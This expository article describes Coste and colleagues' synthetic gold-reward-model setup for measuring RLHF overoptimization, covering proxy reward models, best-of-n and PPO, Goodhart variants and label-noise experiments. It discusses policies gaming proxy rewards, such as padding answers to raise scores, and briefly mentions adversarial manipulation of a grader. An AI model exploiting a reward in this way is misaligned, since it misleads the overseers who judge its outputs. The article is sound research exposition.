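# Thomas Coste's synthetic gold-reward setup for studying RLHF overoptimization with open models

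## Overoptimization, and why a synthetic judge makes it measurable

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimization, a common failure in language model training in which the model's answers get worse while the reward model grading them gives higher scores. In their setup, a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges, and smaller "proxy" reward models are trained on its judgments. A language model is then trained against the proxies, while the gold model provides the true score. They used this setup to test whether several proxies combined would resist overoptimization better than one. Three OpenAI researchers had first run the design on closed models and data, and Coste and colleagues rebuilt it with openly available ones.

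### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The failure arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a pretrained language model into one that follows instructions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the pipeline for one narrow task, summarizing Reddit posts. Researchers first train the model to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People then read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which gives a preference pair. The researchers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Finally, they train the language model that writes the responses, now called the policy, to produce responses that score highly.

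A preference pair holds a winner and a loser but no scores, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. RLHF takes this rule from the statistics of paired comparisons, where it goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the formula assigns high probability to the labelers' choices. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A network that has learned nothing and gives every pair even odds has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response would change no prediction. Raw rewards therefore have no natural zero,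 and researchers have to fix one before they can compare reward models.

Two common ways to optimize against the trained reward model are best-of-n sampling (BoN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). In BoN, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. This doesn't change the policy's weights. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, so the policy changes in many small steps.

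Either method moves the policy away from its starting point, and this change is usually measured by the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For responses written by the optimized policy, the KL distance is the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under that policy and its probability under the initial one. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Zero nats means that the two policies are identical. At 6 nats, a typical response is about 400 times more likely than it was at the start. PPO runs often subtract a multiple of the same log ratio from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues explain that this KL penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model saw in training.

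### A noisy proxy and a broken one

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw it with human judges. They trained policies against one reward model with KL penalties of varying strength, then asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' preferences dropped below what the reward model predicted, and at the strongest optimization the two moved in opposite directions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports overoptimization in a run where the reward came from written grading criteria for medical answers rather than a learned reward model. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

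Researchers usually discuss overoptimization in terms of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that observed statistical patterns tend to "collapse" when someone starts using them as a means of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, two of which matter most here.

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold reward plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality. Whoever picks the responses with the highest proxy scores picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both parts follow normal distributions centred on zero, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score x is

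x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, a proxy score of 2 corresponds to an expected gold reward of 1, and a proxy score of 4 to an expected gold reward of 2. The expected gold reward rises only half as fast as the proxy score, but it keeps rising with more optimization. This kind of noise alone therefore can't explain a gold score that falls.

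"In this sense" covers two assumptions, and both can fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound and the error is independent of it and light-tailed (the chance of an extreme value shrinks at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution). With heavy-tailed error, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy scores while being no better than the initial policy, because a few extremely high errors supply all the reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tails, and distinguish a weak law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Experiments have produced both outcomes. Quality fell in the medical run, whereas Wang, Du and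 colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, who also use gold and proxy reward models, found that gold reward levelled off while 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain had no corresponding gold reward.

The other assumption is independence, and its failure probably explains more of the falling curves. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "extremal Goodhart" for proxies that work in the region where they were fitted and fail outside it. Answer length is the standard example. If longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, a reward model may learn that length is good, and the policy can then keep earning reward by writing answers longer than any in those pairs. The reward model's errors are then concentrated in the outputs that optimization favors instead of being scattered at random.

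Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion by elimination. They sampled rewards from two open reward models, found distributions that looked mostly light-tailed, and concluded that dependence between error and quality probably caused the declines reported in earlier work. This evidence is indirect because they measured the tails of the whole reward, not of the error alone. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's closed reward models may have had heavier tails.

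The shape of the true-reward curve also depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a toy system with a handful of possible outputs and a true reward that starts at 0.31. If the proxy overrates bad outputs that the initial policy rarely produces, optimization raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. If the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward declines from the first step. A rise followed by a fall therefore suggests errors on outputs that were rare when the reward model was trained.

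### The argument for a synthetic judge

A researcher has to plot true reward against the amount of optimization to tell whether optimizing a proxy is bringing smaller gains than hoped or has started to lower true reward. One measurement at the end of training isn't enough, because a policy whose true reward has peaked and fallen can score the same as one whose true reward is still rising. Plotting the curve requires measuring true reward at many points, and studying what moves the peak requires many curves, one for every size of reward model and every amount of data.

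Human labels at that scale cost too much. Estimating a preference rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons, so a curve with thirty points would take 75,000. The whole dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released has 64,832 comparisons, and their training set alone took labelers thousands of hours.

A fixed network gives the same response the same score every time, and running it takes only computing time. Coste and colleagues estimate that generating 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and scoring them all with both proxy and gold models, takes about 700 hours on one A100 graphics processor. That is 12.5 million responses generated and scored, or about five a second.

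Using a gold model in place of human judges is cheaper, but the substitution is justified because the gold model also labels the preference pairs that the proxies learn from. Its score is therefore the truth by definition within the experiment. Once the proxy and gold scales are aligned, the difference between the two scores on any response is the proxy's error, which can be computed exactly. With human judges, that difference would also reflect the judges' own inconsistency. The limitation is that the experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

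### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

The method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used only models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had earlier trained on human preferences for its instruction-following model, InstructGPT. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, after the researchers dropped two smaller ones that barely beat chance. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs.

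The policy generated two responses to each prompt, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring one was always labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth of them to test the proxies. They had also tried picking the preferred response at random, with odds that depended on the scores, but this gave noisier results. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, by BoN and by PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance.

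One prompt in the BoN runs was a riddle that asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, a proxy of 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred samples, it selected a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it selected an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Scores on single prompts vary erratically like this, and the gold model's scores are open to dispute. A regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts, which is another reason the measurement needs an inexpensive judge.

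Those averages follow simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL distance. The gold score R is then close to

BoN: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. A BoN example shows how to read them. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score rises to a maximum at d = α/2β = 2.5, a KL distance of 6.25 nats, where it stands at α²/4β = 1.25. From there it declines, and at d = 5, or 25 nats, the whole gain is gone. For BoN the KL distance depends on n alone, and 6.25 nats corresponds to about 1,400 responses per prompt. Reaching 25 nats would take some 200 billion. On this example curve even n = 60,000, at about 10 nats, gives up less than a tenth of the peak gain, so BoN experiments see little more than the beginning of the fall.

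The RL curve falls more gradually after its peak than the BoN curve does. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero when d is e times larger, at about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance. For BoN, the gain returns to zero at 4 times the peak's KL distance.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying out various forms, not by deriving them from theory. They note that the RL formula can't hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite. They chose the BoN formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still fit when they later ran BoN up to n = 60,000.

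Proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d, so the amount by which α falls below the proxy's slope can be read as regressional Goodhart, the steady reduction due to noise. The β term bends the curve down, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of this bend to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy deliberately manipulates its grader, because they judged their models too weak for it. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that are capable of it.

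Larger proxies did better. With the policy and the data held fixed, both BoN constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For RL, the same α fitted every proxy and only β shrank as the proxies grew, so the gold reward peaked higher and farther from the initial policy. It still fell after the peak with every proxy size tested.

More data helped too, though the trend in the constants was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size hardly learned anything. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons left the average validation loss at 0.686, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

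Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weak spots sooner, though two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

PPO used far more KL distance than BoN to reach the same improvement or the same degree of overoptimization. BoN only selects among samples from the initial policy, while each PPO step changes the policy left by the previous step. KL distance is therefore a poor scale for comparing different methods, though it is a fair one for comparing runs of the same method. The two methods look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score, with PPO reaching a somewhat higher gold peak. Adding a KL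 penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. It only made the run settle earlier, much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

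## The gold model, the proxies and the data

### One instruction through the pipeline

Coste and colleagues illustrate their prompt format with the instruction "What geometric shape has 5 sides and 5 angles?" It comes from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions that Stanford researchers compiled in 2023, each paired with a response from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The policy, the model that answers the instructions, is Pythia 1.4B. It has 1.4 billion parameters and belongs to a family of openly released models that the research group EleutherAI trained in many sizes. A pretrained Pythia model only continues text, so it might well follow a question with another question. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 Alpaca instruction-response pairs, and did the same with the Pythia models they later used as proxies.

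The fine-tuned policy then writes two responses of at most 256 tokens each. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the two responses usually differ. Suppose one response to the question is "pentagon" and the other is "hexagon". If the gold model, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, scores them at 1.4 and 0.6, then "pentagon" is the preferred response.

The proxy's training labels record only which of the two responses the gold model scored higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that leads by 0.8 points has a 69% chance of being preferred, but it gets the same label as one that leads by 8 points. Gao and colleagues labeled their pairs the same way and pointed out that such labels leave out the gold model's confidence. They corrected for this after training by rescaling each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's probabilities on a validation set.

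The proxies train for five passes over pairs from 46,000 prompts. For the mid-sized proxy, each pass takes 359 steps, or about 128 pairs per step. The trained proxies match the label on 60% to 75% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

That accuracy applies to responses from the initial policy, but optimization moves the policy away from them. In a similar experiment, reported in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected responses throughout reinforcement learning and paired each with one from the initial model. The proxy's ranking matched the gold model's on 75.9% of pairs when the collected response contained only tokens that the proxy's training data made plausible in their context, but on only 58.1% when it contained tokens outside that range.

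### How a language model becomes a proxy

A language model's last layer, the unembedding matrix, turns the network's internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A reward model needs only one score, so Coste and colleagues replaced the matrix with a single output.

In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the internal state is a list of 512 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,300 tokens, so the unembedding matrix holds 50,300 × 512 weights, or 25.8 million. Removing it leaves about 44 million, and the new output layer adds only about 512. The same change turns the 14M Pythia into a 7M proxy and the 1.4B Pythia into a 1.3B one. Small models lose a larger share of their weights because the vocabulary stays the same size while the rest of the network shrinks.

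The "44M" proxy in the paper's results is thus the 70M Pythia with its last layer replaced. Fewer than 20 million of its parameters lie between the input and output layers, because Pythia uses a separate table, as large as the replaced layer, to read tokens in. The gold model is about 160 times as large as this proxy and about five times as large as the largest proxy. Coste and colleagues justify the gap by arguing that human preferences are presumably too complex for a network of limited size to capture, so the gold model, which stands in for people, should be too complex for the proxies to capture.

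The weights of the new output start at random values. Training the same model again with another random seed gives a slightly different proxy, and the ensembles are made up of these proxies.

### Where the prompts come from

The division of the data comes from Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a framework for simulating research on human feedback at low cost. They split the 52,000 Alpaca instructions as follows:

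- 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning
- 10,000 for collecting preferences
- 20,000 without labels, for algorithms such as PPO
- 2,000 for validation
- 10,000 held back for future use

The preference split is far too small to supply 46,000 prompts, and Coste and colleagues do not say how many come from each split. If the prompts are all different, they leave out only 6,000 of the 52,000 Alpaca instructions. They must therefore include at least 4,000 from the fine-tuning split, at least 4,000 from the instructions that AlpacaFarm held back, and at least 14,000 of the 20,000 meant for PPO.

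The overlap with fine-tuning seems harmless, since the policy writes new responses and the gold model labels those. The overlap with PPO affects how to read the results, because if PPO used its assigned split, the proxies had already trained on most of the instructions in it. Their errors during PPO then probably came more from unfamiliar responses than from unfamiliar instructions.

The team released its code, the fine-tuned 1.4B policy, the fine-tuned 70M model from which it built most of its proxies, and the gold-labeled preference pairs. It also released 12,600 responses to each evaluation prompt, with their gold scores. Anyone with a new proxy can run best-of-n sampling by scoring these responses with it, without generating new ones or loading the gold model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) built its own proxies from the released 70M model.

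### How much of the original design survives

The setup has few components in common with that of Gao and colleagues, although Coste and colleagues describe the two as identical except for the label noise.

| Part | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | GPT-3 family, closed | Pythia, open |
| Fine-tuning examples | Written by people for InstructGPT | Written by text-davinci-003 |
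| Policy | 1.2B, with some runs at 6B | 1.4B |
| Gold model | 6B, from InstructGPT | 7B, from AlpacaFarm |
| Proxies | 3M to 3B | 7M, 44M and 1.3B |
| Preference data | 100,000 pairs, a tenth held out | Pairs from 46,000 prompts |
| Labels | Higher gold score always wins | The same, or with 25% flipped |
| KL penalty in PPO | Zero, except in one experiment | Zero and several positive values |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 60,000 | 12,500 |

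The claim of a single modification is true of the procedure, which keeps the same steps in the same order and adds only label noise. But the materials changed too, and the paper's methods section lists the open models and datasets it uses. With this many parts changed at once, nobody could trace a difference in results to any one of them. Coste and colleagues did find the same broad trends, and this agreement is more informative because it suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

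Halving the data probably matters little, because it still leaves far more than 2,000 comparisons, the number below which Gao and colleagues' proxies hardly learned anything. The change of gold model may matter more. In the original experiment, the gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and models with a common origin may make the same mistakes. The AlpacaFarm gold model is built on Meta's LLaMA, which doesn't share an origin with Pythia. The gold model and the proxies are still not fully separate, because they were fine-tuned on the same 10,000 responses from text-davinci-003.

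### What the gold score stands for

The gold score counts as the truth only within the experiment, by definition. In other settings, it is a network's estimate of which response a group of crowdworkers would pick, and their choices are only evidence of what people want from an assistant.

To collect the human labels, Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the 10,000 examples and had it answer each of the 10,000 preference instructions twice. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the better response, for a total of about $3,000. The researchers had picked 16 workers from a pool of 34, requiring each to agree with the researchers' judgments on more than 70% of a 25-question test. The guidelines mentioned helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, but left the decision to the worker's preference. About 18% of the choices rated a response only "slightly better", and these counted as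 much as the rest. A reward model initialized from the fine-tuned LLaMA then learned from the choices with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The gold model was trained on fewer than a quarter as many comparisons as it later labeled for the proxies. Its training comparisons contained text generated by LLaMA, but Coste and colleagues used it to score text from a much smaller Pythia model, before and after heavy optimization. The gold model can misjudge unfamiliar text just as a proxy can, but the experiment cannot detect those errors.

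Human labels are a rough record of human intent. In AlpacaFarm, a single worker agreed with the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time. Random disagreement partly averages out when a model learns from thousands of labels, but a taste that most workers share does not. The workers preferred the longer response 62% of the time and responses with lists 69% of the time. Longer answers often contain more, so some of this preference may be sound, but a reward model trained on the choices can't separate that part from the rest. People can also choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball.

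AlpacaFarm's best-known validation result supports using prompted language models to compare training methods, but leaves open how well the 7B gold reward model reproduces human choices. Dubois and colleagues ranked methods once with simulated annotators and once with people, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.98 (0.94 when they counted only the models they had trained themselves). The simulated annotators were GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 with 13 different prompts. In AlpacaFarm's own runs, with people as the final judges, policies overoptimized a reward model trained on the same human labels as the gold model.

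A policy can have a high average gold score and still give bad answers, as some of the examples from Coste and colleagues show. They asked their final policies for the airport closest to Seattle. One policy, trained against an ensemble and among the strongest by gold score, placed Seattle–Tacoma International Airport about 70 miles east of the city, but it is about 14 miles south of downtown. They don't report gold scores for single answers, so we don't know how this one scored.

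### A bias that both models share

Suppose the gold model adds 0.5 points for every extra 100 words of filler, and the proxy has learned to do the same, while a reader would take off 0.25 points. A policy that adds 400 words of filler gains 2 points on both models, but its response is worth 1 point less to the reader. The gap between the proxy and gold scores stays the same, and the curve shows steady improvement.

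If the proxy exaggerates the gold model's bias toward longer answers and adds 0.8 points per 100 words, the padded response gains 3.2 points on the proxy and 2 on the gold model. A researcher would see a smaller gain than the proxy predicted, but no sign that the answers were getting worse. The proxy learns this bias from the gold model's labels, so a proxy that learns its target well will also copy the fault.

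The gold model rewards length only up to a point. When Coste and colleagues ran PPO against single proxies, the policies eventually wrote very long, repetitive answers. One answer about Seattle repeatedly called the airport a major hub. These answers scored well on the proxy but poorly on the gold model. The setup can therefore detect crude padding, at least in the few examples the paper prints, but it would miss moderate padding that the gold model rewards.

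Gao and colleagues called this blind spot the main limitation of their work. They also warned that results from a synthetic setup might not carry over to real ones, because reward models correlate substantially with one another.

To test whether a larger proxy, more data or an ensemble reduces the proxy's errors, a researcher needs a known target that the proxy learns imperfectly. The target doesn't have to be wise, or even human, but it must be hard to learn in roughly the way human preferences are. A large gold model meets this requirement only in part, because people also know things that no 7B network knows, and they change their minds. The setup is therefore better suited to comparing methods than to estimating absolute numbers, such as the KL distance at which a policy trained on real human feedback would start to get worse.

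### Later choices of gold model

Researchers who adopted the design have not always kept its gold model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* kept the AlpacaFarm model and paired it with a smaller policy, Pythia 410M. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also used Pythia and AlpacaFarm's data, but took its gold scores from an OpenAssistant reward model with under half a billion parameters. This gold model is smaller than the larger of the paper's two policies on that data, but much larger than its proxies, which had between 14 and 160 million parameters.

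Dai and colleagues trained their own gold model from Llama 3 8B on 57,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, then used it to relabel 30,000 pairs for proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, so the gold model learned from another model's judgments instead of people's. This makes any link between the gold score and human preference more remote, but that is not a defect in an experiment that needs only a known target.

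Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used two gold models. They evaluated policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters with Skywork's 8B reward model, and policies of about 3 billion with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano is closed, so outsiders can't inspect it and OpenAI can withdraw it. Using it gives up part of what Coste and colleagues gained by rebuilding the experiment with open models. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its win rate on the gold model. A developer working from real human feedback has no gold model and would probably tune each method less well.

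A second judge gives some protection against a bias that the gold model and the proxy share. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* added GPT-4o as an evaluator, and *PORT* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to withstand wrong labels, reports win rates judged by a GPT model beside its gold scores. With LLaMA 2 7B as the policy, PORT's method beat the strongest baseline of its main rival type on both measures, by 0.40 points of gold score and 4.4 percentage points of win rate. The protection is only partial because language models also tend to favor longer responses. In AlpacaFarm, the prompted annotators preferred the longer response 64% of the time, slightly more often than people did.

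Human preferences vary much more than a gold model's scores, and switching to another gold model doesn't change that. Dai and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. *PORT* deals with it as Coste and colleagues did, by deliberately flipping some of the labels, in its case 30%.

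## Label noise as a stand-in for human disagreement

To imitate disagreement among human annotators, Coste and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in a random 25% of the gold-labeled pairs. With one pair for each of 46,000 prompts, about 11,500 labels were wrong. They also kept a clean copy to train the same proxies with and without noise, and they repeated some runs with 35% of the labels flipped.

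The flips affect only the labels used to train the proxies. The gold model scores the policies without noise, and random flips there would have served no purpose. Flipping 25% of a judge's verdicts turns a 60% win rate into 55% and an 80% win rate into 65%, but it never changes which policy wins more often. Dubois and colleagues left flips out of their evaluations for the same reason.

Coste and colleagues justify the noise by citing earlier RLHF studies, in which human annotators typically agreed on only 60% to 75% of pairs.

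### Flip rate and disagreement rate

Flipping 25% of the labels is not the same as having annotators who disagree 25% of the time. Suppose that two annotators each start from the correct label and flip it at random with probability e. They disagree when exactly one of them flips, which has the probability

2e(1 − e)

Two annotators who each independently flip 25% of labels disagree on 37.5% of pairs. They would disagree on 25% of pairs if each flipped only about 15% of labels. The 60% to 75% agreement that the paper cites therefore corresponds to flip rates between about 28% and 15%, so the paper's 25% flip rate is a realistic choice near the noisy end. A flip rate of 35% would lower agreement to 54.5%, which is below that range.

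AlpacaFarm's human labels allow a closer check, since the gold model was trained on labels from the same group of workers. If every worker flipped 25% of the correct labels at random, one worker would agree with the majority of three others 67% of the time. The measured agreement was 66%.

### What flipped labels do to a proxy

When the labels are clean, the response with the higher gold score is always labeled as preferred, so the best prediction is a probability of 1. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore keeps falling as the proxy moves the two scores further apart. With 25% of the labels flipped, the best prediction for even the clearest winner is 0.75, which corresponds to a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1 points.

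The training gradient shows why the score difference settles near 1.1 points. The size of each label's gradient on the score difference equals the probability that the proxy gave to the opposite label. At a lead of 1.1 points, a correct label widens the lead with a gradient of 0.25, and a flipped label narrows it with a gradient of 0.75. Correct labels are three times as common, so the two effects cancel. If the lead grows to 3 points, a flipped label's gradient is about 20 times as large as a correct label's, so the lead shrinks.

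The label noise preserves the correct ordering of responses. Among all the responses the policy might write to a prompt, the best now wins 75% of its comparisons instead of all of them, the middle one still wins half, and the worst wins 25% instead of none. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible proxy would therefore still rank the responses exactly as the gold model does.

Random label flips do the most damage where the dataset has few examples. Suppose a bad habit, such as answering a question with another question, appears in only five training pairs, and the gold model scores the other response higher in all five. After random flips, there is about a 10% chance that the labels favor the habit in most of those pairs. With fifty pairs, the chance would be below 1 in 10,000. A language model has many rare habits, so a proxy trained on noisy labels will probably learn to reward a few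 of the bad ones. Errors like these on rare outputs make the gold score rise and then fall.

Label noise made the proxies in the experiment less reliable. Coste and colleagues found that, at the start of PPO, the five proxies in an ensemble disagreed much more about a response when they had been trained on noisy labels.

A clean label carries up to one bit of information about which response the gold model scores higher, while a label with a 25% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.19 bits. By this rough measure, 46,000 noisy labels carry about as much information as 8,700 clean ones.

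Flips also change what a proxy's accuracy means. If the held-out labels are flipped at the same 25% rate, a proxy that ranks every pair correctly will match only 75% of them. A proxy that matches 60% is ranking 70% of the pairs correctly.

### AlpacaFarm's test of noisy labels

Earlier in 2023, Dubois and colleagues had tested whether overoptimization depends on inconsistent labels. They trained policies from LLaMA 7B with PPO, with best-of-n sampling, and with expert iteration, which fine-tunes a policy on its own best-of-n responses. The preference labels came from one of three sources:

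- human workers
- AlpacaFarm's pool of 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of their labels flipped
- a single GPT-4 prompt, with no randomness in how GPT-4 generated its answers

They then kept optimizing each policy and measured how often its responses beat those of text-davinci-003. People judged the policies trained on human labels, the 13 annotators, with no labels flipped, judged those trained on the pool's labels, and the single GPT-4 prompt judged those trained on its labels.

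Win rates rose and then fell with human labels and with the noisy pool, but they didn't fall with the single GPT-4 prompt. A researcher who used only that prompt would have concluded that optimization could safely continue for much longer than it can. In the GPT-4 results, best-of-n with 1,024 samples was also far ahead of PPO, while in the human results PPO led by 55% to 51%.

GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, almost as often as a single worker did. It differed from the workers in consistency, which Dubois and colleagues measured by how often one label from a source contradicted the majority of three others from the same source. They call this rate the source's variance.

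| Source of labels | Variance | Did best-of-n overoptimize? |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 annotators, 25% flipped | 0.43 | Yes, most strongly in simulation |
| 13 annotators, no flips | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt, 25% flipped | Not reported | Apparently, but less |
| One GPT-4 prompt, no flips | 0.10 | No |

The rows for the pool without flips and for GPT-4 with flips come from an appendix experiment that separates the flips from the mix of annotators. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the flips cause most of the overoptimization. The experiment shows that flips were enough to cause overoptimization, but it changed the amount of noise as well as the kind. If errors are random, a variance of 0.10 corresponds to a flip rate of about 8%, and flipping another 25% of the labels would raise the variance to about 0.38, well above the 0.26 of the pool without flips. More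 disagreement among the 13 annotators might also have caused overoptimization.

The same arithmetic suggests that AlpacaFarm's simulated labels are noisier than human ones. The pool's variance of 0.26 corresponds to a flip rate of about 20% before any deliberate flips. Flipping 25% of the labels raises the total rate to 35%, which predicts a variance of 0.43, the value Dubois and colleagues measured. The human variance of 0.35 corresponds to a flip rate of about 27%. Coste and colleagues use a gold model that is consistent, so their 25% flip rate accounts for all the noise and is closer to the human rate. Their check at 35% matches AlpacaFarm's total.

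Realism was only part of the reason for choosing a 25% flip rate. Dubois and colleagues tried 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and kept 25% because it was the lowest rate at which they saw overoptimization. Coste and colleagues had a similar reason for using noisy labels when they reproduced the earlier best-of-n results. Without noise, they found best-of-n overoptimization hard to observe with the 12,500 samples per prompt their budget allowed. Adding noise is reasonable for testing a remedy, since there must be overoptimization to prevent, but the noisy runs can't show how often overoptimization would happen in practice.

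Noise isn't a requirement for the effect, since Gao and colleagues saw it with clean labels and up to 60,000 samples.

Training on realistic noise also produced a weaker policy. In comparisons with text-davinci-003 judged by people, the policy trained with PPO on simulated labels from the noisy pool won 43% of the time, about the same as the 44% for the policy before PPO. A policy trained with PPO on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50%. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend the noisy simulator for comparing training methods and the consistent one for training a model to deploy.

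### Noise and the size of the dataset

If flipped labels do harm mainly by leaving the proxy too little reliable data, a small clean dataset should also cause overoptimization. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, using the responses, gold scores and training code that Coste's team released. They trained 44M-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 pairs, with clean labels and with 25% flipped, using four random seeds for each combination. They ran best-of-n on 800 prompts, with up to 12,600 responses per prompt.

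Khalaf and colleagues did see overoptimization with clean labels, in their runs with 10,000 and 20,000 pairs. It was stronger with noisy labels and easier to see with less data. This fits the difficulty Coste and colleagues had in observing it with 46,000 clean pairs. It also fits the estimate that 46,000 noisy labels are worth about 8,700 clean ones, which is close to the size of Khalaf and colleagues' smallest clean dataset. The match is only suggestive because, unlike Coste and colleagues, they drew all their pairs from a pool of 1,000 prompts, so even their smallest dataset had at least ten pairs per prompt on average.

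Their results were also less regular than a simple account of noise would predict. With some proxies, the gold score fell from the very start of best-of-n sampling. In some noisy runs with 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, it fell or stayed flat at first and then rose at large n. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that errors may appear earlier when a proxy has had more data, but they don't explain the later rises. Training for five passes over many pairs from the same few prompts may also have let the proxies memorize flipped labels.

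### When close pairs flip most

Uniform flips are unrealistic because they make an annotator as likely to prefer gibberish to a correct answer as to pick the slightly weaker of two good answers. A common alternative is to draw each label at random using the Bradley–Terry probability, which depends on the gap between the two gold scores. The label is a coin toss when the scores are equal, but it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000 when one response leads by 8 points.

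Labels drawn this way also show how strongly the gold model prefers one response to another. Over many similar pairs, the stronger the preference, the less often the labels favor the lower-scoring response. Given enough data, a proxy could recover the gold scores up to a constant, whereas clean labels and uniform flips reveal only their order.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) sampled labels this way in a larger version of the gold-model experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The experiment compared 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. Sampling gave 33.6% of these 300,000 pairs a different label than the gold scores alone would have given.

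They wanted to know how the highest gold score that best-of-n can reach depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their mathematical model, the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N independent draws from such a distribution exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log N), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. From this they prove that

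gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

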